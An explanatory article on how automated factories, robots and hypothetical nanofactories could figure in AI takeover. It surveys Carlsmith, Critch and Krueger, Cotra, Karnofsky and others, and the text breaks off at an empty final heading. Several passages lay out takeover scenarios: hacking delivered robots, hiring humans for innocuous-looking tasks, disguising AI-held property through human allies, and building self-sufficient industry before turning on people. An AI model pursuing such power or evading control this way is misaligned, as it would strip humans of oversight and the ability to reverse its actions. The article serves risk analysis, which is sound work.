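# Nanotechnology and automated factories as dual-use infrastructure in AI takeover risk

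## What these facilities are and how they entered AI risk analysis

Automated factories and molecular nanotechnology are two ways of making physical goods with very little human labour. In an automated factory, software-controlled machines do nearly all the physical work. Many plants already run some of their steps without people, but very few run all of them that way. Molecular nanotechnology is a proposal to manufacture products by placing molecules with atomic precision, and a nanofactory would be a machine that makes everyday-sized objects this way. Nanofactories do not exist, and scientists still dispute whether one could work.

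Analysts of AI risk group nanotechnology and automated factories together because a facility that turns instructions into machines would make an AI system less dependent on people. An AI system can write code, move money and persuade people, but it relies on them for electricity, replacement chips, repairs and other physical work. Such a facility could also make housing, medical equipment and solar panels much cheaper, so choosing not to build one would mean giving up real benefits.

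### The two kinds of facility

A plant that makes electric motors takes in steel sheet, copper wire and magnets. Presses stamp the steel, winding machines wrap the wire, robot arms assemble the parts and cameras detect defective ones. If software runs nearly all of this, the plant is an automated factory, even if a technician still comes in to clear jams. A fully automated factory needs nobody on site. Most real plants are less automated than that, and the degree of automation varies by task. Car makers have used robots for welding and painting for decades but still employ people to fit wiring and trim.

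A factory with no workers can still depend heavily on people elsewhere. The motor plant needs the lorry, the power station, the wire supplier and whoever maintains its software. Engineers use the word closure for the share of parts, materials, energy and instructions that a production system can supply for itself. The motor plant has low closure despite its automation, while a network of mines, smelters, chip plants and machine shops that built one another's equipment would have high closure.

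The phrase "automated construction facility" covers factories that make machines, as well as robotic construction, in which machines dig foundations, raise walls and lay cable. The two belong together because a factory that makes robots cannot expand for long unless something also builds the next one.

*Looking Forward*, the opening chapter of a popular introduction to nanotechnology, describes a nanofactory as something like an automated factory, with conveyor belts and swinging robot arms, but a million times smaller and a million times faster. The engineer K. Eric Drexler outlined a more definite design in 1992. As Freitas and Merkle (2004) describe it in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the machine would take in a solution of small organic molecules, sort and orient them, and pass them through ten stages in which progressively larger machines assemble progressively larger components.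 After about an hour, it would produce an object weighing about a kilogram and measuring some 20 centimetres across. Nobody has built the machine, so these figures describe only a design on paper.

The word "nanotechnology" often causes confusion. It now often refers to work in materials science and on making very small devices that is largely unrelated to Drexler's proposal, according to notes from a conversation with him published by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (2015). For example, a sunscreen containing nanoparticles is nanotechnology in this sense, but it has nothing to do with nanofactories. The same notes treat "atomically precise manufacturing", a common alternative name for Drexler's proposal, as roughly synonymous with the older term "molecular manufacturing".

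### AI takeover and human seizure of power

AI takeover means AI systems gaining control over humanity's future that people can no longer reverse. An AI system that shuts down a port does damage, but this isn't a takeover if people can reopen the port. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses a similar definition, the permanent disempowerment of more or less all humans, and stresses that this need not involve a single ruling machine. Many AI systems could compete and bargain among themselves while people had no say. Carlsmith compares this to the situation of chimpanzees, who are powerless even though no one person or institution rules the world.

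Policy documents more often use the term "loss of control", but define it differently. According to a summary by ASIS, an association of security professionals, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for cases in which at least one AI system operates beyond anyone's control and regaining control is expensive or impossible. This definition is broader than takeover because it would include a program that copied itself across the internet and resisted deletion, even though the program might have no power over anything important. Even under this broader definition, some experts consider loss of control implausible, while others take the prospect seriously.

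A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Carlsmith distinguishes this from incompetence. A system that tries to make money on the stock market but loses it through a bad forecast is not misaligned, because it had the right objective. Not every misaligned system is a takeover risk, either. Carlsmith imagines an AI that runs an electrical grid for two towns and, because of a flaw in its objectives, cuts one of them off during certain storms. People could die, but Carlsmith worries more about systems that try to gain power or stop people from correcting them, which this one does not.

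An AI system could use a factory or nanofactory for its own ends, or people could use the AI and the facility together to seize power. Suppose a company runs a thousand robot factories through one AI system. In an AI takeover, the system uses the factories for ends that nobody at the company chose, and the directors lose their influence along with the rest of humanity. If people seize power instead, the system obeys the directors, and either they or a general who has pushed them aside ends up in charge.

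Some definitions of misalignment blur this distinction. In the passage that ASIS quotes, Bengio and colleagues count a system as misaligned if its goals conflict with the intentions of "developers, users, or society more broadly". By that definition, an AI that loyally helped a general stage a coup would be misaligned, since most of society would object. Under the narrower definition, which includes only developers and users, the same AI is dangerous because it is aligned with the general.

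The narrower definition is more useful for thinking about factories, because takeover by an AI and takeover by a person using AI need different remedies. A lock that accepts orders only from an authorised official might stop an AI that acts alone, but it would not stop an authorised official who wants to be a dictator. Some cases involve both risks. For example, a faction could hand its factories to an AI to win a struggle with its rivals, and then be unable to take them back.

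### "Dual-use" and "access control"

A technology is dual-use, in the broad sense, when its ordinary beneficial use and its harmful use draw on the same capability. Legal definitions vary. *Double-edged tech*, a brief from the European think tank CFG, cites the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement that it says 42 countries recognise, which applies the term to items, including software, that serve both civilian and military purposes. A US regulation on pathogen research uses a broader definition that includes work that might affect public health, crops, animals, the environment or national security. The 2023 US executive order on AI, since rescinded, applied the term to general-purpose AI models because of what they might be able to do, such as help with biological weapons, deceive the public or replicate themselves. The EU's AI Act covers some of the same risks without using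 the term.

If "dual-use" means "also useful to an army", a regulator will look for factory equipment with a recognisable military purpose. But an AI takeover is not a military use by any state, and it might involve quite ordinary equipment. The broad sense of the term fits the subject better, though it has the drawback of covering almost anything that makes things.

Access control is any technical, legal or organisational limit on who or what, including an AI system, may operate, instruct, buy or copy a facility. An export licence, for example, is a legal limit that requires the exporter of a sensitive machine to get permission before shipping it, to keep the machine from hostile buyers. A rule that two named people must approve each new product design would be an organisational limit.

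Experience with AI chips suggests that such limits are hard to apply to general-purpose equipment. CFG argues that treating every advanced chip as dual-use may be an overreaction, since several American universities hold between 100 and 300 of a sought-after model for academic research. The concern is large accumulations of chips and how their owners use them. Monitoring this would require ways to verify a chip's location and switch it off remotely, which existing chips lacked when the brief was published. Robot arms pose much the same problem, because a single arm is harmless and a customs form for ten thousand of them does not show what they will build.

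### From self-copying automata to robots and factories

The earliest work was mathematical. By 1948 John von Neumann, one of the designers of the modern computer, had worked out in general terms how a machine could build another machine like itself. *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter on the history of self-reproducing machines, explains that his main goal was to create automata complex enough to tackle hard scientific and engineering problems, and that he thought reproduction with inherited changes might produce them.

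His design has three units and a tape that holds a coded description of a machine. A building unit reads the description and constructs the machine, a copying unit duplicates the tape, and a control unit coordinates the two. If the tape describes the apparatus itself, the apparatus produces a second one with its own tape, which can then reproduce in the same way. The apparatus uses the tape both as instructions to follow and as an object to copy without interpreting it. Without this direct copying, the description would have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on without end.

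*Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata* (Burks, 1969), by the editor who completed von Neumann's book on the subject, describes how von Neumann first pictured a self-reproducing machine physically. The machine floats on a lake among an unlimited supply of loose parts: switches, girders, sensors, artificial hands, and tools for cutting and joining. It recognises the parts it needs as they drift past, picks them up and assembles them. Von Neumann then replaced the lake with a grid of squares, each of which can be in one of 29 states, because the rules of motion added complications and helped little in understanding the logic. The grid was the only version he designed in detail before his death in 1957. A single machine with its tape needed about 200,000 squares, and nobody ran even a simplified version on a computer until the 1990s.

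Two features of von Neumann's design matter for the later debate. First, the machine is a general-purpose maker, because the apparatus that copies it can also build anything else that can be described in terms of its parts. Second, the design depends on the lake to supply finished components indefinitely, and it leaves out fuel, energy and repair. In terms of closure, von Neumann solved only the problem of instructions. Anyone who wants to build a real self-copying factory also has to work out how to supply its components, fuel and energy and how to repair it.

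Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) applied the idea at the scale of molecules. The physicist Richard Feynman had talked about manufacturing at very small scales in 1959, and Drexler imagined "assemblers", tiny machines that would build objects atom by atom, including more assemblers. He predicted medical robots that clear blood vessels and machines that remove pollutants, and warned of runaway replication, or "gray goo". He also coined the term "clanking replicator" for self-copying machines of ordinary size, the large-scale counterpart of the nanofactory.

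In his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler replaced the swarms of free assemblers from his 1986 book with the factory-like system described above, and in 2007 he called self-replicating assemblers needlessly complex and inefficient. Readers who know only the 1986 version tend to argue about a design he no longer recommends. The Open Philanthropy notes emphasize the difference between the capabilities described in the two books.

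In the 1990s, writers began to link nanotechnology with superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all intellectual work. By the end of that decade, some writing on military power treated assemblers and human-level AI as joint prospects for the early twenty-first century. In 2004 Freitas and Merkle included a section on replicators and AI in a technical survey of self-copying machines. The pairing was attractive because nanotechnology offered a way for a mind inside a computer to affect the physical world, while superintelligence offered a way to do engineering that sceptics thought too hard for people. The resulting scenarios were vivid, but they were rather weak evidence because they used one speculation to support another. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that brought AI takeover to a wide audience, still drew on molecular nanotechnology for illustration.

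Computing hardware has since advanced far more than nanofactories, which still exist only as designs. Freitas and Merkle cited a conservative estimate that matching the computing power of a human brain would take 10 to 1,000 teraflops, where a teraflop is a trillion arithmetic operations a second. A single data-centre chip of the 2020s reaches the upper end of that range at reduced numerical precision, although this hardware comparison does not settle what the software can do.

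In 2021, Carlsmith had already given prominence to automated infrastructure, a more ordinary route to power for an AI than nanotechnology. He listed factories, laboratories, vehicles and electrical grids, and singled out general-purpose robots and fast, flexible automated manufacturing as especially important. After 2022, as chatbots turned advanced AI from a distant prospect into a product, more of the discussion shifted to robots and factories, and new terms came into use. An "industrial explosion" is accelerating physical growth in which robots and factories build more robots and factories. "Self-sufficient AI" means AI systems, with the industry that sustains them, that could persist and grow without humans. Robots and factories require no new branch of chemistry, companies already have commercial reasons to build them, and anyone can count them. Nanotechnology remains in the argument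 as the faster but far less certain route.

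## Why control of general-purpose production counts as power

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) points out that arguments for a sudden AI takeover typically leave out the concrete physical steps. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who doubts the whole case for AI doom, lists power over the physical world as a separate step in that case, between the arrival of superhuman AI and the failure to make it behave well (*The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, Understanding AI).

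Factories that take their orders from software are one way an AI might get that power. The argument that they would provide it has four premises:

1. Lasting control of the world needs physical means.
2. Automated production turns instructions into physical objects.
3. The more general and rapid the production, the more options it gives whoever directs it.
4. An AI can direct automated plant with fewer willing humans than ordinary industry requires.

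If all four are true, whoever directs general-purpose automated production has a form of power, and an AI could hold that power with unusually little human help. Whether any AI would want to is a separate question.

### The four premises

An AI could achieve a lot by influencing people, but it would also need physical systems to keep its data centres running. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, and two colleagues looked for ways an AI could cause human extinction. *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, his article in Scientific American, reports their conclusion that the AI would need four things: the objective of causing extinction, control of key physical systems such as chemical manufacturing, the ability to persuade people to help it and hide its actions, and the ability to keep operating without people. One of their scenarios required a few hundred megatons of potent greenhouse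 gases, which would have to be produced on an industrial scale.

Extinction is a more demanding goal than takeover, though. An AI that wanted only to rule would need physical means to keep control, but it could leave people alive and have them do the work, as dictators do. Automation matters because a ruler who depends on human workers can lose them.

Automated production turns instructions into objects, but the instructions only select among things the machines can already do with the materials at hand. A new file can make a milling machine cut a different bracket, but no file will make a steel press wind copper wire. It is also much easier to wreck a plant through its software than to make something useful with it. The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm that reportedly put about 1,000 centrifuges out of service at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant in 2010 (*Dimensional Characterization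 and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*). Stuxnet is good evidence that hostile code can reach industrial machinery, but not that it can use that machinery to build things.

The most direct link between production and power is generality, the ability to make many different things. Carlsmith defines power loosely as the type of thing that helps many different agents pursue many different objectives. A warehouse of solar panels helps anyone who wants electricity, but a plant that can make solar panels one month and pumps or drones the next helps people with very different aims, and keeps helping them when their circumstances change. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) restates an inference that many writers draw, that more power and resources will improve an AI's chances of achieving almost any goal. That would give an AI a reason to want factories. It is much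 less clear whether real systems would act on such reasons. The same paper cites Rose Hadshar, who concluded in 2023 that it is hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking by misaligned AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

Automation makes even a human owner less dependent on willing staff. If the owner of an ordinary car factory wants to make something his staff would object to, he needs engineers to redesign the line, buyers to order unfamiliar parts and machinists to run the job, and any of them can refuse, resign or call the police. In an automated factory, the same change mostly requires a new program and a new order for materials, so fewer people have to agree. That number can fall much further than the number of people who still work there, because a technician who clears jams without knowing what the parts are for is hardly a check on the owner.

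Holden Karnofsky made a rough calculation in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. Under his assumptions, the computing power that trained the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. If the capacity to plan and manage became that plentiful, machines that could carry out the plans would be the scarce resource.

*Agent Manufacturing* (2026) argues that strategic power in industry shifts towards the software that directs factories. Software can move between countries more easily than furnaces can, so a country that has many factories but relies on foreign software to direct them is in a different position from one that also has its own software. The paper is about states, but an AI could also end up directing plants it does not own. The owner of such a plant would keep one advantage, because they could still enter the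 building and cut the power.

### Automated infrastructure and prepotent AI

Carlsmith discusses factories under one of eleven factors that could affect whether an AI's bid for power succeeds. He has in mind an AI that outperforms the best humans at tasks such as engineering or hacking, makes plans, and understands what it could gain from power over people. Other things being equal, he writes, automated infrastructure seems much easier for such an AI to control than infrastructure that needs human labour. He adds that automation may be far more widespread by the time anyone builds one. He singles out robots and flexible manufacturing, which matter because an AI that controlled them could build or do many more things.

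This is a fairly modest claim. Carlsmith offers the list partly to show that even very capable AIs may face serious constraints, and some of the other entries suggest that success would not be easy. For example, research and manufacturing can require large facilities that people would notice, and some science needs laboratories, workers and slow physical experiments. In 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and in 2022 he raised it to more than 10 per cent. Those figures cover his whole argument, including whether people build such systems and fail to correct them, so they are not estimates of how likely an AI is to use factories.

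Carlsmith's argument also depends on the AI having goals. He observes that a power-seeking AI would work against the people trying to contain it, unlike nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) define a concept that doesn't rely on this assumption. They call an AI system or technology "prepotent" if deploying it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and if no group of humans living at the time could stop or reverse the transformation, even if every one of them agreed that they should. Steering the change into a different form does not count as stopping it.

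They name three capabilities that might make an AI prepotent:

- **Technological autonomy** is the ability to outdo the combined efforts of the world's top scientists, engineers and industry professionals. An AI with this ability might build prepotent systems, or might expand its own work in the physical world until people could not contend with it, much as other animals cannot contend with human industry.
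- **Replication speed** is the ability to copy itself and use up physical resources too quickly for people to intervene.
- **Social acumen** is the ability to manipulate nations into giving up control of their resources.

Critch and Krueger compare fast replication to a virus killing a large organism. The virus only has to overwhelm or evade its host's immune system, and it can do that without being more generally intelligent than the host. They prefer to start from replication rather than superintelligence because an AI could be dangerous without being better than people at almost everything.

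By this definition, an automated industry that people can still switch off is not prepotent, however large it grows. Prepotence also differs from takeover. Self-copying machines could spread unstoppably without governing anything, and people might still be able to steer a prepotent technology somewhat after losing the ability to stop it. Critch and Krueger still regard prepotence as very dangerous, because humans need particular ranges of temperature, air pressure and oxygen, while machines can already work under the ocean and on Mars. They think prepotent AI is probably possible in principle, but they don't estimate how likely anyone is to build it.

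If Carlsmith is right, the main concern is a plant that is flexible and easy to command, since a planner could put it to many uses. On Critch and Krueger's account, a plant that copies itself very quickly is also a concern, even if it makes nothing else and no person or AI has any plan for it.

### Five properties, five facilities

Five properties of a facility affect how much power it would give to whoever directs it. Generality is the range of products it can make without new equipment. Speed is how soon it can turn a new design into a finished object and how many it can then make in a given time. Replication is the ability to make more of the facility's own equipment, which depends on its closure, the share of its own parts it can produce. Independence from human labour reduces the number of people who could refuse to cooperate. Concealability is how long the facility could work on something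 forbidden before anyone noticed.

Speed matters partly because it leaves people less time to react. Critch and Krueger quote a 1960 example from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, in which a bottle factory runs on a program that maximises productivity. The owner may go bankrupt, with an enormous stock of bottles he can't sell, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener worried more broadly about a machine that acts so fast and irrevocably that people don't have the information to intervene until it has finished.

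If machines can copy themselves, control of a few could become control of many, at a rate that depends on how long each round of copying takes. An AI might not need to hide a facility if people like what the facility makes. Carlsmith notes that a power-seeking AI could rely heavily on peaceful means, such as selling valuable goods and services, and that at some point it might operate openly with human support or tolerance.

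The table rates four real kinds of facility and a hypothetical one, the nanofactory, on the five properties. The ratings are rough judgements about typical examples, and those for the nanofactory assume it would work as its proponents describe.

| Facility | Generality | Speed | Replication | Independence from human labour | Concealability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car plant | Low: presses and fixtures suit particular models | High output, but slow to change product | Low: does not make its own presses or robots | Partial: people still fit wiring and trim | Very low |
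| Shop of programmable machine tools | High for metal parts, low for complete products | A new part in hours or days; small output | Partial: can cut many machine-tool parts but not the electronics | Partial: people load material and change tooling | High: small and ordinary-looking |
| Chip fab | Low, although its chips have very many uses | Weeks or months per batch | Very low: relies on specialist equipment makers | High for moving wafers, low for maintenance | Very low: costs billions of dollars |
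| Remotely operated laboratory | High for experiments, low for goods | Hours or days for many experiments; tiny output | Very low: does not make its own instruments | Partial: the client needs no staff on site, but the operator does | Moderate: the operator sees the orders but may not know their purpose |
| Nanofactory (hypothetical) | Very high | About a kilogram an hour | High, if it could make all its own parts | High | High: could be small enough for a table |

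None of the four real facilities rates highly on every property, and existing plants seem to trade generality for output. The car plant can finish a vehicle every minute or so because its equipment suits that vehicle and little else. The machine shop can make brackets, gears or pump housings, but only in small numbers, and somebody has to assemble them into a working machine.

The chip fab is about the least flexible plant in the table, but its chips can run any program, and an AI might want more computing power. A plant that makes a narrow range of products can therefore still be very useful to many different agents. The remotely operated laboratory is closer to the opposite. Its users can try many things but make almost nothing in quantity, so most of its value lies in what they learn.

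The facilities could also make up for one another's gaps. For example, robots assembled at the former car plant might use chips from the fab and metal parts from the machine shop. A regulator who assessed each site separately could correctly conclude that none was general-purpose and overlook what they could make together.

The nanofactory rates highly on every property because it is only a design, and its proponents chose those properties. The car plant rates lower partly because real car plants have worn tools, late deliveries and defective parts.

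### Objections and replies

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, responds to the reasonable objection that most factories are too specialised to repurpose. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he argues that cars and robots have similar components, so people could convert car factories to make robots, much as countries at war have redirected civilian production to military goods. He imagines superintelligent AI in a data centre controlling robots as they weld and screw parts together, perhaps after a stage in which it coaches unskilled human workers.

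Wartime conversion is good evidence that specialised plants can switch to making other products over months or years. It is weaker evidence that an AI could convert them against people's wishes, since wartime governments could give orders openly and draw on whole workforces. Conversion by an AI looks most plausible if people cooperate because they don't yet see a threat.

An AI might not need to convert a factory whose ordinary products were already useful to it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes an AI that gains a physical foothold by hacking humanoid robots built for warehouses, factories and homes, though it acknowledges that robots were rudimentary at the time. RAND also raises the possibility that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. In these scenarios, the factory makes what its owners ordered, and the AI takes control of the products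 after delivery. The factory's specialisation would not be an obstacle, but the AI would still need the robots to be capable, numerous and poorly secured.

A second criticism is that supply chains and human staff act as checks. AI Impacts, a research group, points out that AI systems run on electricity from power plants that people operate, so an AI that killed everyone would probably doom itself. Factories with low closure, meaning they can make few of their own parts, depend on people and suppliers at even more points. Some of these checks are much stronger than others. A motor plant that loses its wire supplier can probably find another, whereas a chip fab relies on equipment that very few companies know how to make.

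The usual reply is that an AI could find willing humans. Carlsmith mentions payment, promises, persuasion and coercion as ways to control human labour. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) suggests that an AI could hire people to do physical work and even guard its hardware. Karnofsky similarly argues that an AI without a body could still be dangerous, because it could recruit human allies, operate robots remotely and earn money through research and trading. He compares it to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who want to bring down civilisation and can reach it only through the internet, and he thinks people would be right to worry about them.

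This reply complicates the argument about factories. If an AI could hire all the workers it needed, automated production would be only a convenience and the fourth premise would matter less. Carlsmith allows for this when he says that the importance of human labour depends partly on how much flexible automated infrastructure an AI controls. Labour and automation can substitute for each other, but they differ in reliability. Any recruit might inform on the plan, and a plan that needs thousands of workers for ten years could fail because of their doubts or quarrels. Automation would remove this problem only to the extent that it also covered the supply chain. If a plant still depended on outside suppliers, people at those companies could stop production.

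The most basic objection is that the argument is circular. An AI that can seize a country's factories must already have beaten the people who protect them, so it already has the power the factories are supposed to provide.

Control of a plant may be easier to get than the power it yields. A stolen password might be enough to redirect badly secured machines, and if those machines could make more machines, a small initial advantage could grow. An AI might also acquire factories through ordinary business decisions, without seizing them. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a future in which people gradually cede control to AIs that begin to behave in unintended ways only years or decades later. By then, people may be unable to take automated operations back.

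The circularity objection does work against some scenarios. An AI with the social acumen that Critch and Krueger describe might persuade nations to surrender their resources, including their factories, and better security for factory software would not prevent this.

Even in those cases, production could matter for keeping power. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) describe an AI that first overpowers humanity and could then use robotics, nanomachines and chip manufacturing to rebuild the infrastructure it needs. They call this particular sequence quite unlikely and offer it only as an illustration. In this scenario, the AI needs manufacturing to maintain its own hardware after human resistance has ended. Whether it could do so depends on how close it has come to being self-sufficient.

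## Whether an AI takeover needs its own industry

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, thinks the term "artificial general intelligence" has become too vague to forecast. She proposed self-sufficient AI as a more concrete milestone. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) describes this as a population of AI systems that could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely even if every human suddenly died.

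The definition covers physical equipment as well as ability. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra imagines AIs that could build and maintain power plants by operating robots, in a world where people still do that work. If everyone died, the AIs might not get enough robots working in time to save the grid. She expects any gap between ability and equipment to be short, because AI companies and chip makers would race to automate their own work once AIs could do it. She doubts that regulation or physical bottlenecks would delay automation by more than a couple of years.

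### What self-sufficient AI would have to do

Without people, an AI's most urgent problem would be keeping the power on. Robots would have to maintain, repair and eventually replace the generators, the transmission lines and the buildings that house the chips. The chips wear out too, and AI Impacts estimates that a GPU, the kind of chip that runs most large AI systems, lasts about five to seven years.

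Increasing the number of AIs would be harder than maintaining the existing ones. For a while the AIs could multiply through software alone, for example by training smaller models that run on less hardware. After that, they would need more chips. In Cotra's example, robots mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, use lithography machines to make chips from them, and build new data centres and power stations. In the long run the AIs would also have to find substitutes for scarce materials, cope with heat and pollution from their own industry, and protect themselves against rare events such as geomagnetic storms. No existing industry comes close to meeting all its own needs in this way.

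### Extinction, takeover and robots

Arguments about AI takeover use self-sufficiency in three different claims:

- An AI that killed all humans would have to be self-sufficient to survive.
- An AI would have to be self-sufficient to take over.
- An AI would need robots to take over.

The case that an AI takeover needs its own industry is strongest for extinction, because AIs that still needed people would doom themselves by killing everyone. Vermeer calculates in Scientific American that even a pathogen with 99.99 per cent lethality would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To kill the survivors, an AI would have to keep working after the collapse of the society that supplied its electricity and spare parts.

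Even so, an AI might be able to attack before it had a complete industry, provided it could build one before its equipment failed. Chips that last five years or more would give it some time, and stocks of fuel would last longer with nobody else using them. AI Impacts replies that an AI relying on this would be risking its future on skills it had never tested. A commenter on the post objects that it overstates the difficulties by missing obvious ways to reduce them. The argument also depends on the AI wanting to survive. AI Impacts concedes that an AI without long-term goals might not care, although it would then have less reason to seek power.

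### Why dependence on people could be a weakness

The argument that takeover requires self-sufficiency rests on the leverage people would otherwise keep. A data centre can't move, and people could cut its power, withhold spare parts or bomb it. A blackout would stop an AI that depends on the grid, while people could live through it. If the AI turned on humanity while it still relied on human workers, they would have a reason to use that leverage, so a cautious AI would build its own industry first.

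But building the industry could expose the plan, and an alarmed government could attack the plants before they were finished. AI Impacts makes a similar point about practice, arguing that people would notice an AI making semiconductors or running its own grid much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. Some writers conclude that only nanotechnology would avoid these problems, because it might grow quickly and out of sight.

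That conclusion holds only if the AI has to build in secret. If it acquired its industry through ordinary business, people would help with whatever the machines couldn't yet do, and it could practise chipmaking with the fab owner's approval. The argument from vulnerability therefore works well against a sudden attack in an economy like today's, but much less well against an AI that waits for people to automate the economy.

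### Ruling through human workers

An AI might take over without any industry of its own, by getting people to work for it. Cotra thinks AIs could plausibly take over the world and keep robust control while still depending on humans for key physical tasks. They might also manipulate or coerce people into building the infrastructure that would make them self-sufficient. In that case, an independent industry could result from the takeover.

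Robots are not essential to this route. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, defines the "powerful AI" he expects as a system that has no body but can give directions to people, order materials and control existing equipment through a computer.

Karnofsky's post on Cold Takes suggests how such an AI might protect itself from a power cut. Its human allies would rent servers and buy land for it. Because the property would officially belong to people, the authorities might struggle to recognise it as an "AI headquarters". Over time the AI could gather enough weapons and allies to make other countries hesitate to attack, as many fairly small states have done. Karnofsky offers this as speculation. His AI does go on to build factories and robots, but it relies on disguise and deterrence until then.

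Human rulers have always depended on other people's labour, and that dependence has rarely been enough to remove them. Workers who want to stop a ruler have to act together, at some risk, without knowing who else will join. If the ruler were an AI, a crew that shut down a power station to stop it might also black out their own city. But regimes do fall when soldiers and officials stop obeying, and an AI that ruled through people could fall the same way, so it is harder to be sure that humanity could never reverse its takeover. Self-sufficiency would make the AI's rule more permanent, but it might hold power for a long time without it.

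AI systems were already hiring people in 2026, on a very small scale. Fortune (2026) reports on Andon Labs, a company that lets AI agents run real businesses. When its café needed a barista, the lead agent posted the job, screened applicants, interviewed them by phone and made offers. At the company's San Francisco shop, an agent called Luna hired two full-time workers, but Andon Labs, which is run by humans, formally employs them and guarantees their pay.

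Mona, the AI manager of the company's Stockholm café, was not very good at the job. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) relays the company's account that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they had to point out that the eggs would probably explode. It also ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. An AI manager that needs staff to correct its grocery orders is far from able to run an economy. The episode also suggests that today's agents need their workers' judgement as well as their physical labour, which gives those workers more influence.

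RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for individual tasks. It reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks, according to *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), and its front page, *Hire humans for any task*, now claims more than 787,000 profiles. The paper argues that attackers who needed physical help once had to recruit accomplices slowly, through personal networks or criminal forums, and that a marketplace open to software removes much of this difficulty.

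Those figures count people who signed up and are weak evidence of how much work agents commission. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* found offers such as $100 to hold up a sign saying an AI had paid for it, and concluded that the site was probably a gimmick. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter tried the site and earned nothing. A later review, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), accepts that software agents use the site and that some of the use is abusive, but calls for studies of other platforms before anyone generalises about how common such use is.

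The review also points out that a dangerous project can consist of steps that each look harmless. This weakens the objection that recruits would inform on an AI's plan, since a courier who collects one parcel has nothing to report. Dividing the work this way helps less when the work needs skill and continuity. Nobody can run a power station through unrelated errands, and an AI that wanted to replace the operators of a chip fab would need people who knew the fab. AI Impacts argues that winning over everyone with the relevant skills would be much harder than persuading a small group of the AI's choosing.

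### The forecasts of Cotra and Lee

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagreed about how soon AI could do without people altogether. Cotra thinks full self-sufficiency is more likely than not within ten years. In January she had written that it might come within five. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens. Neither is forecasting a takeover, which could come earlier or not at all.

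Cotra expects companies to automate software and physical work in parallel while AI becomes much more intelligent. Lee's caution comes from reporting on robots. Six years before the debate, he visited George Mason University to see Starship's sidewalk delivery robots. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has since grown a great deal, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee can't say exactly why, but he suspects a combination of maintenance, engineering work and thin profit margins.

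#### Hands and brains

Companies already make humanoid robots, but the robots are not yet very useful. Cotra leans towards blaming the software that controls them. If she is right, better AI could make existing robots much more useful. Lee thinks the robots' bodies are inadequate too, especially the hands. A human hand has many touch sensors and moves very precisely. A robot that dances well may still struggle to pick up an object without crushing it, because that takes precise control of force.

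The moderator, Clara Collier, brought up an essay by the roboticist Rodney Brooks. As she recalled it, he argues that engineers lack even the sensors to record what a skilled hand feels, so there is little data to train the software on. She also gave the usual reply, that robots can make up for a weak sense with a different one, as self-driving cars do by adding lidar and radar to their cameras.

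Lee concedes that robots might not need human-quality hands. If robots were cheap and reliable, people could redesign the world's machines with bigger knobs, and the robots could still do most tasks. Much of his case therefore depends on cost and durability rather than dexterity.

#### Repair and scale

A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days. Lee contrasts this with a human body, which can work for decades in all sorts of conditions and heal its own cuts. A robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor will not earn back its cost. Even with a working prototype that matched human abilities, he would expect it to take 10 to 20 years to get 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots into use.

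Cotra asked whether forecasters should simply extrapolate once everyone agreed that the robot bodies were good enough and production was doubling every year. Lee accepted that manufacturing costs fall predictably as output grows, but said that reliability improves less predictably. He said that Waymo's self-driving software handled about 99 per cent of cases correctly a decade ago, but it was very hard to predict how long the rest would take.

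Cotra's ten-year forecast is much easier to defend if robots are durable and a self-sufficient industry needs only millions of them. If factories made 10,000 humanoids this year, a figure Cotra used as an illustration, and doubled their output annually, they would make about 10 million a year after ten years. Reaching 100 million a year would take more than 13 years. If each robot lasted a year, an output of 10 million a year would keep 10 million at work. If each lasted only a week, the same output would keep about 200,000 at work. Annual doubling is itself an assumption, and Denain and Rivière (2026) stress in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that robots are physical objects.

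#### Tacit knowledge in chip fabs

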